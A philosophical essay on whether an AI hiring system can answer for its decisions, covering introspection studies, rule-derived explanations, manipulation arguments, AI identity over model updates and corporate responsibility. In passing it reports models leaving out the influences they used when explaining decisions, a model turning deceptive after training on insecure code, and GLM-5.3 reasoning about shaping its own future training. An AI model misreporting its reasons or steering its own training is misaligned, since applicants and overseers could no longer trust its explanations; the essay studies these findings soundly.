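Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) uses *concept injection* to test whether models can report their own internal states. Experimenters add the pattern associated with a concept to a model's internal activity and ask whether the model notices anything. Lindsey concludes that models can accurately report their own states but do so inconsistently. Models can also misdescribe how they do a calculation. The mechanistic study, which altered internal states while keeping the visible text fixed, also found evidence that the states cause the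 reports.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that Lindsey's conclusion is too strong. To count as introspection, it says, a report must contain information that the input alone does not supply, and must come from a representation of the model's own processing, such as a representation of having guessed. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) cites studies in which models predicted their own behaviour better than other models could. By contrast, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which models' verbal judgments about grammar matched their own internal probabilities no better than those of other models, and it calls the overall evidence mixed.

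The positive results do not yet show that a model can accurately tell an applicant why it rejected them. Detecting a disturbance in its own processing is much easier than identifying which of forty facts in an application settled the rejection. A model might pass every concept-injection test and still be wrong about whether the career gap was the reason.

### People misreport their reasons too

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described experiments in which people confidently gave reasons that had not caused their choices. Shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings tended to pick the pair on the far right, yet none mentioned its position when asked why. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues introduced research on *choice blindness*. Participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the experimenters sometimes secretly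 handed them the other photograph. Most did not notice the switch, and many explained a choice they had not made, sometimes by pointing to features that only the face they had rejected had.

Given these findings, if misreporting one's reasons were enough to rule out answerability, it would rule out people as well as machines. But this does not make the machines' reports any more accurate, and the two cases differ. The shoppers apparently didn't know that position had influenced them, whereas the models in Young's study usually mentioned the hint in their reasoning and then left it out of the answer. A closer human parallel is a recruiter who records in her notes that the owner wants his nephew hired, then writes to the other applicants about their qualifications instead. We would not excuse her on the grounds that people can be unaware of what influences them, because she knew.

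Choosing a colleague can also involve more deliberation than choosing stockings. If a recruiter writes down her standard, checks forty applications against it and changes her mind twice, her stated reasons have had many chances to affect her decision. She may still be wrong about some of her motives, but we can't tell from the experiments how often that happens when people deliberate carefully.

The human evidence better supports the view that answering for a decision requires less than self-knowledge. Smith's egalitarian, who treats race as a reason not to hire someone, may never discover this by looking inward, and a colleague might have to show her the pattern in her decisions. She can still answer for those decisions if she takes the evidence seriously and stops treating race as a reason.

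The hiring system could be in the same position, and in one respect a better one, because the firm can rerun an application with the gap removed and show the system the result. Nobody can do this with a recruiter. The system would then have to give that result more weight than its own record of its reasons, and defend or revise what the test revealed. So it could answer without introspection, provided somebody ran the tests. If it kept insisting that the gap had played no part, it would be failing to answer, however good its remarks about training were.

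Testing the model will not recover every reason for a decision. Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026), in *Transparency as Answerability*, examined a recruitment tool that a municipality was preparing to adopt. They point out that "Why was the candidate rejected?" is a question about the whole process, including the criteria and the competition as well as the algorithm. They use "answerability" to mean whether the structure of the process contains the information needed to settle a given question, which is narrower than a party's standing to justify itself. If that information is missing, an explanation may satisfy the applicant but can only be an approximation. If the firm kept no record of which criterion was in force in March, neither the system nor anyone else could truthfully say why it rejected someone that month.

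### Deriving the decision from rules

Engineers can also build a decision process in which the stated reasons have to be the operative ones. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) presents such a system, VERDICT, which decides whether a patient is eligible for a clinical trial. The paper calls a decision *accountable* if others can examine, justify and contest it, so in this sense nobody needs to be open to blame. Its definition is

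DECIDE(*y*, *x*, Π) = (*d*, γ, ρ, δ)

where *y* is the set of requirements, *x* is the case and Π is a set of policies for filling in missing information. Suppose, to take a hiring example, that a job requires a licence and three years' experience. An applicant has two years' experience and does not mention a licence, and the firm has no policy on unmentioned licences. The procedure would return four things:

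| Output | In the hiring example |
|---|---|
| The decision, *d* | Not eligible |
| The trace, γ: the logical steps to the decision | Two years is less than the required three |
| The assumptions, ρ: values that neither the case nor the policies supply | The applicant holds a licence |
| The pivotal conditions, δ: what would have to change to reverse the decision | His two years of experience |

In VERDICT, a language model translates the trial's criteria and the patient's record into formal conditions. A *solver*, a program that checks whether logical conditions can all be true at once, then derives the decision. A related program finds the smallest set of changes that would reverse the decision, and the language model puts the results into plain English. If the pivotal conditions change, the decision must change too, because the same logic produces both. The paper calls this property *self-faithfulness*.

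Self-faithfulness can be tested by removing the reasons a system gives for a decision and checking whether the decision changes. This complements the hint test, which starts from something that influenced the decision and checks whether the explanation mentions it. The researchers asked ordinary language-model matchers why a patient was ineligible, edited the record to remove the stated obstacles and ran the matcher again. The best matcher reversed its decision in 65.0% of cases and the worst in 26.6%. Asking one matcher to list every change needed for eligibility raised its rate only from 48.9% to 57.7%. Faulty edits may explain some of the failures, since a clinician who checked a sample of the edits judged about 80% of them valid.

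VERDICT's own rate is 100% by construction, but only within its formal representation. If the language model misreads the record, the solver will reason correctly from wrong information. On one set of 363 pairs of patients and trials, VERDICT disagreed with the official judgments 59 times. Ten disagreements came from misread text, and 31 from differences over how to treat missing information. The gain in faithfulness did not reduce accuracy. On a scale where 1 is perfect, VERDICT scored 0.828 on this set, against 0.776 for the best of the ordinary matchers using the same underlying model. In blind comparisons, a clinician preferred its explanations to one rival's in 13 of 16 cases and to another's in 11 of 16. The evaluation was modest, with one clinician and synthetic patient records, but the ordinary matchers' failures on the reversal test are large enough to matter.

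A firm could use the same design to check licences and years of experience, and it would help with any legal duty to give reasons. It would work much less well for a criterion like "makes colleagues better at the job", because a language model would have to turn a warm but vague reference into a yes or a no. Most of the judgment lies in that step, and the solver's guarantee does not cover it.

VERDICT also takes its rules as given. If the applicant asks why the job needs three years' experience, the trace can show him that the rule applied, but not why anyone should accept it. The firm could add a rule for choosing rules, but it would have to get that one from somewhere too. The second firm's system is a candidate for authorship because it chose what merit means. A solver cannot make that choice, because its rules already contain it.

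The firm could have the system choose the criterion by judgment and write it down, then have a solver apply it to each application. Barring errors in reading the application, every rejection letter would then state the rule that settled the case. Nobody could guarantee in the same way that the system's stated reasons for the criterion were its real ones. But choosing the criterion would be a single decision, which the firm could test at length before any applicant depended on it.

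## Whether the judgment would be the system's own

Suppose the firm's tests show that its hiring system chose the criterion for the reasons it gives. A critic can still object that the system prefers people who help their colleagues because of the outlook it acquired in training, and that its trainers decided what to reward. If its values came from them, its judgments may be theirs too.

### Manipulated people

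Philosophers have examined the same worry in stories about people. In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Alfred Mele describes two equally talented philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann works twelve hours a day and loves it. Beth has thought for years about how to live and values many things above philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann, so he hires brainwashers who secretly erase Beth's competing values and install Ann's. Beth then works as hard as Ann and, on reflection, approves of her new life. Mele thinks that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, although their minds are now alike in every relevant way. If he is right, whether a value is someone's own depends partly on how they acquired it.

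Fischer and Ravizza's account includes a historical condition of this kind. A person makes the process behind her choices her own by *taking responsibility* for it. To do this, she must see that her choices make a difference in the world, accept that others may fairly resent or thank her for them, and hold both beliefs on appropriate evidence. Children usually learn to do this as adults praise and scold them. Beth never took responsibility for the way of thinking that the brainwashers gave her. Even if they had also implanted a sense of responsibility, it would not have rested on evidence.

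A developer could likewise train a model to write "I take responsibility for my decisions", and the sentence would show very little. The second firm's system would come closer to making that judgment its own if it had reached it by seeing that its criterion had kept some applicants from getting a job and that its correction reopened their cases.

In Mele's later *zygote case*, the agent has no earlier self to override. Diana is a goddess in a universe where the past and the laws of nature determine everything that happens. She assembles a zygote atom by atom because she has worked out that it will become a man, Ernie, who will perform a particular act thirty years later. Ernie grows up thoughtful and self-controlled, and he performs the act after careful deliberation. In a stronger version, Diana plans everything he ever does.

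Derk Pereboom, in *Living Without Free Will* (2001), connects manipulation to ordinary life through a series of four cases. In each of them, a man called Plum kills a man called White for selfish reasons, after deliberating in a way that can respond to reasons:

1. Neuroscientists control Plum's reasoning directly.
2. Neuroscientists program Plum at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly, and then leave him alone.
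3. Plum's family and community make him selfish through strict training.
4. Plum is an ordinary person in a world where earlier events determine everything he does.

Pereboom thinks that Plum is not responsible in the first case and that no step in the series makes a relevant difference. He concludes that Plum is not responsible in the fourth case either. A critic who wants to exempt only machines cannot use this conclusion, because it would also exempt the recruiter if her world were like Plum's. Such a critic has to find a step that does make a relevant difference and show that machines are like the cases before it.

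Fischer finds a difference between the first two cases. In the second, the scientists who shaped Plum at the start of his life did not replace a way of reasoning that was already his, so the one they gave him can still be his own. Fischer says the same about Ernie. Mele, too, has written that people who think responsibility is compatible with determinism should regard Ernie as responsible. Engineers can alter a model's internal activity while it is making a decision, which resembles what happens to Plum in the first case. Training a model before its release looks more like the second or third case.

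### The case against designed agents

Hakli and Mäkelä (2016), in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, use the story of Ann and Beth to argue against robot responsibility. Most sceptics name a capacity that robots lack, and engineers then promise to add it to the next generation. Hakli and Mäkelä assume for the sake of argument that engineers will succeed in giving robots consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect on their values. They argue that the robots would still not be responsible, because their makers engineered these capacities.

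Hakli and Mäkelä start from the fact that a robot needs some initial goal, because without one it would do nothing, not even learn. In reinforcement learning the goal is a *reward function*, a rule that scores the robot's behaviour. The designers choose it, and the robot cannot get rid of it. In Mele's terms, such a goal is "practically unsheddable" and therefore compelled. Everything the robot learns later grows out of this goal, so it makes no difference if the robot behaves in ways nobody predicted. Hakli and Mäkelä contrast this with a soldier's son who becomes a mercenary, comes to doubt what he is doing, gives up nearly all his old values and becomes a peace activist. They ask whether we can even imagine this story about a robot.

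One reply is that people do not choose their genes or upbringing either. Hakli and Mäkelä accept this, but say that the *kind* of influence matters. They also say that the source of a compelled goal need not be a person, in which case evolution can compel people too. Nobody chooses to want food or to care about their own children, and few could stop if they tried. The peace activist presumably relied on something he had not chosen, such as a dislike of suffering, when he judged his old life. Having a goal one cannot give up therefore does not distinguish robots from people, and Hakli and Mäkelä would have to identify some other difference.

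Their picture also fits language models less well than it fits simple robots. Trainers use the reward function to adjust a model, and the second firm's system does not use it when reading applications. A model may learn to seek reward for its own sake, but we would have to check each model to find out whether it has.

In *Designing responsible agents*, Gudmunsen (2025) replies to Hakli and Mäkelä that designed agents can be responsible on every mainstream theory of responsibility. The theories differ in how hard it would be to design such an agent. On Harry Frankfurt's view, for example, a person's history is irrelevant to her responsibility as long as she identifies with the motives she acts on.

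Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias (2017) set a stricter test, which separates Ernie from ordinary people. They define the *causal source* of an action as the factor with the strongest and most dependable influence on it. Diana is the source of Ernie's deed, since he would have acted differently if she had planned differently. Parents hardly ever have that much control. By this test, the trainers would be the source of the hiring criterion if they had aimed at it and would have brought it about in a wide range of circumstances. The trainers of a general-purpose model have probably never thought about what makes a good colleague. Suppose the system picks one criterion for a hospital ward and another for a sales team, and drops either when it turns out badly. Its own deliberation then explains the criterion better than anything the trainers intended. The trainers might still be the source of a more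 general leaning, such as a preference for cooperative people, so the criterion could belong to the system more fully than the outlook behind it.

### Values that a maker can rewrite

People can make inherited values their own by examining and keeping them, as Walton's physician does with the standards of her profession. This counts for more if they could have given the values up. The hiring system meets this description when it changes its criterion in response to the applicant's objection, as long as it would have kept the criterion if the objection had been bad.

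But the vendor can retrain the system at any time, which is the clearest difference between the system and a person. A newly trained system is like Ernie, who had no earlier values. Retraining it later is more like what the dean did to Beth, because it replaces the system's existing values without persuading it of anything.

The vendor's power to retrain the system is less of a threat to the judgment being the system's own than the use of that power. If the dean had had brainwashers available but never used them, Beth's values would still have been hers. Similarly, if the system settles on a criterion and the vendor leaves it alone, the criterion has the same origin as it would if retraining were impossible. But once the vendor knows about the criterion, it is answerable for its decision to leave it in place.

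Developers often change the values they give their models. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* points out that OpenAI writes its specification of model behaviour for zero to three months ahead, and that Anthropic expects the constitution it wrote for its Claude models to change in important ways. Forethought argues that today's choices will still influence later models, so some of these values may last longer than developers plan.

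Retraining can also change a system's values unintentionally. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then gave malicious or deceptive answers to half of a set of unrelated questions, while models trained on secure code gave none. A later explanation is that training had shifted the model's whole character, because this fit the examples more easily than learning one narrow habit. A vendor that retrained the hiring system to write shorter letters could conceivably also change how it judges merit.

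The system might not notice that the vendor had retrained it. *The Artificial Self* emphasises that developers can copy, edit and simulate AI systems without the systems' knowledge, and argues that this gives the systems different strategic reasons from people with the same goals. Such changes also affect the systems' answers. If the retrained system told an applicant that it had changed its mind about solitary workers, the statement could be sincere but false, because the vendor had made the change. To answer truthfully, the system would need access to a record of its own updates.

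In October 2026 the safety lab Apollo Research published *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026). Højmark and Newman found that the model occasionally reasons, unprompted, that developers may train on its outputs, so its current actions could make similar behaviour more likely later. It also sometimes considers what kind of agent it wants to be. This looks like concern for its own values, which might surprise a critic of machine authorship.

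The finding proves little about ownership, however. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the habit grew out of reward-seeking and reasoning about how tests work. OpenAI has found that such reasoning can become so elaborate that researchers struggle to tell whether a model thinks it is in training. GLM-5.3 also seemed to believe that its developers shared the goals it was protecting, so it was not defending its own values against theirs. And protecting a value from change is different from owning it, since a person can protect a prejudice by refusing to listen to any argument against it.

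### What would answer a year later

Suppose the system rejects an applicant in March, and he asks for its reasons a year later, after the vendor has replaced the underlying model. He could be addressing his question to at least four different things: the old model's weights, the running copy that read his application, an agent with a memory, or the company's whole service.

A model's *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts and that, together with the model's design, determine how it responds to an input. If the vendor has kept the old weights, the firm can load them again and put the question to the model. But making a decision does not change a model's weights, so they hold no record of the applicant. The reloaded model would have to read his file as if for the first time, though it would have the same way of thinking. *Model weight preservation* makes a related point about AI welfare,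 that storing the weights may not keep alive every entity that might have interests.

Weights are a poor candidate for other reasons too. The philosopher David Chalmers, whose arguments Beckmann and Butlin summarise, objects that a model behaves too differently across conversations to have one coherent set of beliefs and desires. The weights used to choose staff for this firm might be used to write horror stories for another customer. An answerable party must also be able to revise its judgment, but if the party is a particular set of numbers, changing them produces a different party. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes models that researchers trained to hold one of five conceptions of what "I" refers to. On one of these conceptions, the model is its weights and ends only when no copy of them exists. A model that saw itself this way could survive the update as a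 copy on a storage disk, but it could not learn anything from the complaint.

The second candidate is the running copy, but it is not obvious what counts as a copy. Beckmann and Butlin prefer the *virtual instance*, which is the model as it runs on a single conversation, on whatever hardware. A copy cannot be a particular machine, because a company may process successive messages from one conversation in New York, Texas and California, and each machine handles many conversations at once.

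Jonathan Birch argues that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step of the computation to the next, and that the persisting partner in a conversation is an illusion. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the model also stores intermediate results for each token it processes and looks them up when it processes later tokens. Llama 3 70B stores them through 8 attention heads in each of 80 layers, so its prediction after 100 earlier tokens can draw on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 separate links to earlier processing. Some of these links carry something like an intention. When researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", a representation of "rabbit" became active before the model had written any of the line, and it steered the line towards that ending.

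A new model cannot use these stored results, so it has to reread the transcript and compute its own. If it took over after the words "His hunger", it might work toward "habit" instead. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that a conversation that switches models probably involves one mind after another. Moving the *same* model to another machine is less disruptive, because when it rereads the transcript it ends up in almost exactly the same internal state.

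If the firm has kept both the old weights and the full transcript, it can recreate nearly the state the system was in when it rejected the applicant, whereas a recruiter's state of mind from last March can't be recovered. However, the system probably chose its criterion in one conversation and read his application in another, so the instance that rejected him would not be the one that chose the criterion. Beckmann and Butlin's *model-persona* view might solve this problem by counting a model and the stable character it adopts as one individual across conversations, but that individual would not persist through a change of model.

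An agent with a memory can more easily persist through a change of model. The hiring system keeps a file of its criterion, its reasons and its appeals, and each new copy reads the file and continues from there. Chalmers allows for something similar within a conversation. On his *thread* view, the individual is a series of instances, each taking over the conversation from the last, and the series can continue when the model changes.

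A stored memory does not guarantee that the system now speaking treats it as its own. In the experiments in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026), agents' standing instructions first asserted a persona and then stopped asserting it. The persona remained in the conversation history, but some agents dropped it on the second turn and reverted to "I'm Claude, an AI assistant". The experiments compressed scheduled turns into a short time, so they do not show what would happen over a year. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* argues more generally that a persona can persist because infrastructure remembers it, even though no single process that could bear liability has continued. The paper also counts it against a system that outsiders can edit its memory. This is a practical worry because a firm that rewrote the memory file could leave the agent sincerely defending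 reasons it never had.

*The Narrative Continuity Test* (Natangelo, 2025) proposes five requirements for a language model to remain the same interlocutor over time: memory, persistent goals, self-correction, a stable style and meaning, and a stable role. It argues that current designs systematically fail to support them. Some of these requirements matter more to the applicant than others. He needs a party that can find out the original reasons, treats the rejection as something it must defend or correct, and lets the result govern its later decisions, but he has no reason to care if the system's prose has changed.

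A new model working from a reliable file could do all of this. If Beckmann and Butlin are right, it would still be a new mind answering for a predecessor's judgment, though they accept that the best way to count such minds may depend on the purpose. For answering a complaint, continuity of standards, records and willingness to correct mistakes seems more important than continuity of internal states, and on that basis the agent with a memory is the best machine candidate. There is no precise answer to how much the model could change before the agent became a different agent.

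The company's whole service, including its models, instructions, filters and staff, would survive the update most easily. *How to Count AIs* (2026) distinguishes a "thin" problem of identity, connecting what an AI does to the person or company behind it, from a "thick" one about the AIs themselves. In its imagined incident, several copies of Claude act alongside agents from other companies, and it is unclear whether the copies are one agent or many. The applicant only needs the thin problem solved to know where to send his letter. But people at the company decide when to update the service and may write its replies, so an answer from the service might just be an answer from the company.

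### Standing behind one's word

Even an agent that lasted long enough might be unable to mean what it told the applicant. The philosopher Robert Brandom holds that asserting something is making a commitment. Someone who says that a coin is wholly copper is committed to saying that it conducts electricity and to denying that it is aluminium, and she has to defend the claim if challenged. Her actions must also fit the claim. In one of Brandom's examples, a two-year-old walks into a room and announces that the house is on fire, but is not about to grab a favourite toy and run. The child cannot really mean it, because he does not grasp what follows from it.

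Sparrow and Flenady (2025) apply this to machines in *The Testimony Gap*. They argue that if asserting something means taking responsibility for it, machines cannot assert or testify, because they cannot be responsible. They compare machfor outputs to the squawks of a parrot that has learned to say "That is red" whenever it sees something red. We can learn from the parrot as we learn from a thermometer, but we are then responsible for relying on it. They conclude that a machine's output is worthless as evidence unless a person vouches for it, and they call this the *testimony gap*. On their view, when the system writes that the team needs somebody who can train new colleagues, nobody has yet told the applicant anything. A manager could vouch for the letter, but if the applicant disputed it, "the machine said so" would at most excuse her and would not justify the claim.

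The argument depends on the premise that machines cannot be responsible, which is the point in dispute. Sparrow and Flenady acknowledge this. They explain the premise by tying responsibility to remorse and punishment, but they say that any other explanation would do as long as the reader accepts that machines cannot be full moral agents. They appeal to a near-consensus among critics, yet one of the statements they quote, from Hakli and Mäkelä's *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), is only about "present-day robots and AI agents". The argument therefore gives no independent reason to think that a later machine could not answer for a decision. It does show how much depends on the premise, because if a machine cannot be responsible, even a perfectly faithful explanation from it is only information about the machine, like a reading on an instrument.

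They also observe that ChatGPT could report that a red thing is not green but could not stop at a red light, and they take this as evidence against its having the concept of red. This objection is weaker for systems that act. The hiring system sends the offers that its criterion supports, and the firm can check whether the system's actions match what it says.

To stand behind its letter, the system would have to accept what follows from it. If the applicant was rejected because the team needs a trainer, then an otherwise equal applicant with a record of training people should have done better. The system would have to reconsider if the rejected applicant showed that he had trained apprentices, and it could not also hold that his career gap was the deciding reason. It would have to keep track of these consequences in other conversations and after updates. It would also have to treat the letter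 as its own act, which Keshet says transformers cannot do.

The system would also need something to lose. People who make careless claims lose the authority to have others take their word. A firm could impose a similar penalty by withdrawing the system's power to reject anyone until its explanations improved, but whether the loss would matter to the system is unclear.

Finally, other people would have to give the system the standing to make commitments. Brandom thinks a person cannot have this standing alone, any more than she can become a good chess player just by thinking she is one. She needs recognition from people whose judgment she recognises in turn. Fenoglio builds on this idea by treating commitment as a standing and not an ability. For the hiring system, recognition would mean applicants could challenge its letters and successful challenges changed its decisions. The system would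 in turn have to treat applicants as entitled to judge its reasons, and not just as a source of complaints to process.

Brandom's favourite model of commitment is the common-law judge, who decides a new case in the light of earlier ones. She may depart from precedent, but she owes later judges a justification, which they may reject. The law continues as judges are replaced. Similarly, a replacement model could follow the old system's rulings or explain why it did not, without claiming to have made them. The applicant who came back after a year would then get an answer that counted in later cases, though it would come from the successor of the system that rejected him.

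## Companies and other institutions as a precedent

Companies and courts already answer for decisions made by people who have since left. If an applicant complains a year after a firm rejected him, the firm has to defend or correct the decision even if the recruiter now works elsewhere. Some philosophers think that institutions like these are agents in their own right, and that the case for holding them responsible could extend to AI systems.

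List argues in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that "the firm decided" is more than shorthand for "its managers decided". Economists explain what firms do by attributing goals and beliefs to them, and scholars of international relations treat states the same way. In List's view, if we cannot explain something's behaviour without treating it as an agent, we have a provisional reason to think that it is one. The argument applies only to organised groups. Attributing beliefs to the pedestrians who happen to be on a street, as a group, would explain nothing, and even a strike is something that individual workers do together.

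A problem about voting makes it harder to maintain that a group's views are just those of its members. The sceptic could hold that view even while granting that such talk is useful.

### A verdict that most of the judges reject

Kornhauser and Sager (2004) describe three judges hearing a claim for breach of contract. The defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and he broke it.

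| | Was there a contract? | Did he break it? | Is he liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's views are inconsistent even though each judge's own views are consistent. If the court votes separately on whether there was a contract and whether the defendant broke it, it finds him liable, although two of its three judges think he is not. If it votes only on the outcome, he wins, but the court cannot explain why, because a majority thinks there was a contract and a majority thinks he broke it. Kornhauser and Sager called this the *doctrinal paradox*. The philosopher Philip Pettit saw that it could affect any group that has to give reasons for its decisions, and this general problem is called the *discursive dilemma*.

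Each judge can answer the two issues in four ways, which makes 4³ = 64 patterns for three judges, and the two ways of voting conflict in only six of them. But the conflict can be more extreme than in the table. Suppose that liability also required the plaintiff to have suffered a loss, and that each judge thought a different one of the three requirements was unmet. Each requirement would still pass by two votes to one, so a court that reasoned from the requirements would find the defendant liable even though none of its judges thought he was. List cites mathematical results showing that a group cannot in general keep its views consistent if it settles each question only by its members' views on that question, unless it does something drastic, such as letting one member decide everything.

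This matters for answerability because a defendant who asks why he is liable can get a good answer that may not be any judge's own. The judge who writes the opinion might have to defend a ruling she would have voted against. She can answer for her votes on the issues, but the court made the ruling.

However, the dilemma does not show that the court understands its ruling. A spreadsheet could count the votes on each issue and print "liable", but nobody would expect it to justify that verdict.

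### Conditions for holding a group responsible

In *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007), Pettit sets out three conditions for holding an agent responsible, whether it is a person or a group:

1. It faces a morally significant choice, in which it could do something good or bad.
2. It has the understanding and the evidence that it needs to judge the options.
3. It has the control that it needs to choose according to that judgment.

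Suppose a firm is deciding whether to mark applicants down for career gaps. Doing so could be unfair to people who were ill. The firm can commission evidence, hear arguments in a committee and record a conclusion. It can then instruct its recruiters and discipline those who disobey.

The third condition is the most disputed, because a firm does nothing unless some person acts, and that person seems to have the control. Pettit replies with the example of water boiling in a sealed flask. One molecule cracks the glass, but the heat ensured that some molecule would. Similarly, a firm can control a rejection by arranging its procedures so that somebody will send it. Critics object that this is not causal control, and that an agent has to cause what it answers for. They can add that some person arranged the procedures, which is often true, but procedures can also develop over many years without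 anyone designing the whole.

Pettit's main example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200 people. List recounts that an inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, yet the courts held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster. Pettit and List think the company itself should have borne responsibility. List's earlier chapter *Group Responsibility* (2019) uses this kind of reasoning to support corporate liability, including criminal liability.

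List also cautions that an entity must meet the conditions for responsibility before we can hold it responsible. A shortfall of human responsibility does not show that something else must be responsible, or we would have to blame hurricanes for the damage they cause.

### List's argument about machines

List adapts Pettit's conditions for his argument about AI. To be fit to be held responsible, an entity must be able to make judgments about right and wrong and respond to them, have the information it needs to assess its choices, and have control over those choices. None of these conditions explicitly requires a biological body. List thinks that agency can run on biological, electronic or social "hardware". He suggests that a company is an artificial intelligence that runs on people, in which case corporate responsibility is already an example of AI responsibility.

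He concludes that a future AI system could be responsible for what it does, though he did not think the systems of 2021 were. Whether a particular system qualifies is an empirical question. One sign would be what Pettit calls *conversability*, which means others can challenge the agent with reasons and get reasons back. Pettit argues in *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation* that corporations are conversable and that conversable agents are fit to be held responsible.

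List's first condition requires *judgments* about right and wrong. The comparison with companies does not show whether the second firm's hiring system makes any, even though the system seems conversable when it accepts the applicant's objection and reopens old cases.

List also proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system, or a legal representative, is fit to be held responsible. A reply, *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, objects that requiring moral AI is too onerous, because it is technically difficult and there are other ways to check a system's quality. This seems right about safety, since a machine that reads X-rays can be reliable without being a moral agent. The objection is weaker in hiring, where applicants want to know who decided what counts as merit, as well as whether the system works.

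List is much more cautious about moral standing. A university can own buildings and sign contracts because this helps it to serve people, and he calls such rights *derivative*. An AI system might gain derivative rights for similar reasons. But he thinks that nothing can matter for its own sake unless it is conscious or could become so, and he saw good reason to think that neither companies nor the AI systems of the time met that condition. He leaves open that later machines with more brain-like designs might. So a machine could be responsible even if nobody could wrong it. The firm might give its hiring system a right to see old personnel files, so that it could answer appeals properly, and could still delete the system without wronging it.

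### What the human members contribute

In one respect, the case is easier to make for machines than for companies. A company's views depend on its members' views and its procedures, so List needs the results about voting to show that the company is more than its members. An AI system's designers are not parts of it. They shape it much as parents influence a child, and we do not normally hold parents responsible for what their adult children do.

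The other differences favour companies. When a firm's ethics committee is told that a criterion is unfair, its members understand what unfairness is. A machine has no members to supply that understanding. List acknowledges this but replies that conversability can be built in more than one way, so a machine would need a different mechanism. That may be true, but companies provide no example of conversability without people, so evidence that a machine could have it would have to come from studying machines.

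Members also bring feelings and a conscience. *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility* (Courtenage, 2023) describes Stephanie Collins's view that a responsible party must be able to be aware, in a felt way, that it will do wrong. An organisation can have this awareness through its members, but she thinks a machine cannot have it at all. Whether or not blame requires feeling, a member's conscience can help an organisation correct itself from within. An employee who is ashamed of a criterion can refuse to apply it, complain to the board or go to a newspaper, and the firm can replace the manager who chose it. A vendor can replace a bad model too, but the correction comes from outside the system.

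Courtenage does not think consciousness is required for responsibility, since people blame and boycott companies they know are not conscious. He objects to machine responsibility on grounds of control, because designers give a machine its goals and its way of choosing, which he compares to secretly manipulating a person. Founders design companies too, but a company's members have values that did not come from its charter, and they can rewrite the charter based on those values. A machine's developers can rewrite its design, but they are not part of the machine. If the machine rewrites itself, it judges the changes by the values its design gave it.

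One reply to Hakli and Mäkelä's argument about engineered robots was that people also revise their values by relying on values they did not choose. Courtenage's version has a further weakness. He says that manipulation excuses an agent only if it is total, and that a company is not totally manipulated because its members are partly free of its design. By the same standard, a machine would need only partial freedom from its design. He accepts that a sufficiently "weak" design might provide it, and imagines a robot whose makers tell it to make people happy and leave it to learn how. The hiring system, told only to staff a department, may be a similar case. It also learns from applicants, whose objections nobody designed. Courtenage does not say how weak a design would have to be, so we cannot use his argument to determine whether the hiring system's design is weak enough.

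### Critics of group responsibility

The precedent holds only if groups are really responsible. According to a student thesis by Jacobsen, Manuel Velasquez regards talk of a corporate group as only a metaphorical way of talking about people. On another individualist view, each member is responsible for the joint outcome, together with the others. In *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, Spiegel (2026) asks whether groups exist at all, and contrasts group agency with the psychologist Michael Tomasello's account of how individuals align their intentions.

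An individualist can accept everything in the table of judges and still say that the judges may be jointly responsible for a verdict most of them reject, because they all knew how the court combines its votes. This account works well for three judges who sit together, but less well for the first firm. That firm's idea of a "high performer" comes from years of hiring by managers who mostly never met and did not know that anyone would train a tool on their choices.

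Some critics accept the comparison between machines and groups but conclude that neither is morally responsible. List notes that Hakli and Mäkelä argued this in 2019. Someone who is more confident that machines cannot be responsible than that companies can might well agree. But even if individualists are right that a company's responsibility belongs to its members, that would not by itself rule out responsible machines. A machine has no members to bear its responsibility, so individualists would need a different argument to show that it is not responsible.

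### Machines, companies and the people behind them

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, compare machines with companies in more detail. They distinguish minimal agents, which have beliefs and goals and act on them, from moral agents, which can also respond to moral reasons. They work on the assumption that companies are moral agents and autonomous machines are minimal ones, though they allow that it could be the other way round.

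They reject the idea that a responsibility gap could force us to treat either as responsible. They define a gap as a case in which blame is fitting but no human being can be blamed, and they argue that this is incoherent:

1. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone.
2. If there is a reason to do something, it must be possible to do it.
3. So if blame is fitting, it must be possible to blame someone.

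Someone who believes in responsibility gaps can avoid the contradiction by using Johannes Himmelreich's definition. He says a gap exists when nobody is responsible for something a minimal agent did, but a human who did the same thing would have been. This definition does not say that blame is fitting. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that a minimal agent is more like a small child than an adult, and nobody is puzzled when a child does damage and is not to blame. This is a fair reply, but if a firm put a small child in charge of hiring, people would want to know who made that decision.

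Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would agree, because they think people are too quick to stop looking for someone to blame. They call people who contribute directly to an agent's decisions *operators*, and people who design, maintain or regulate the agent *enablers*. A company has both, while a fully autonomous machine has only enablers. In one of their examples, a factory machine injures a worker because managers never put safety measures in place. The staff who ran the plant that day have an excuse, but the managers are indirectly to blame. The same reasoning applies to a self-driving car whose engineers were negligent, and would apply to a hiring system that nobody had tested for unfairness.

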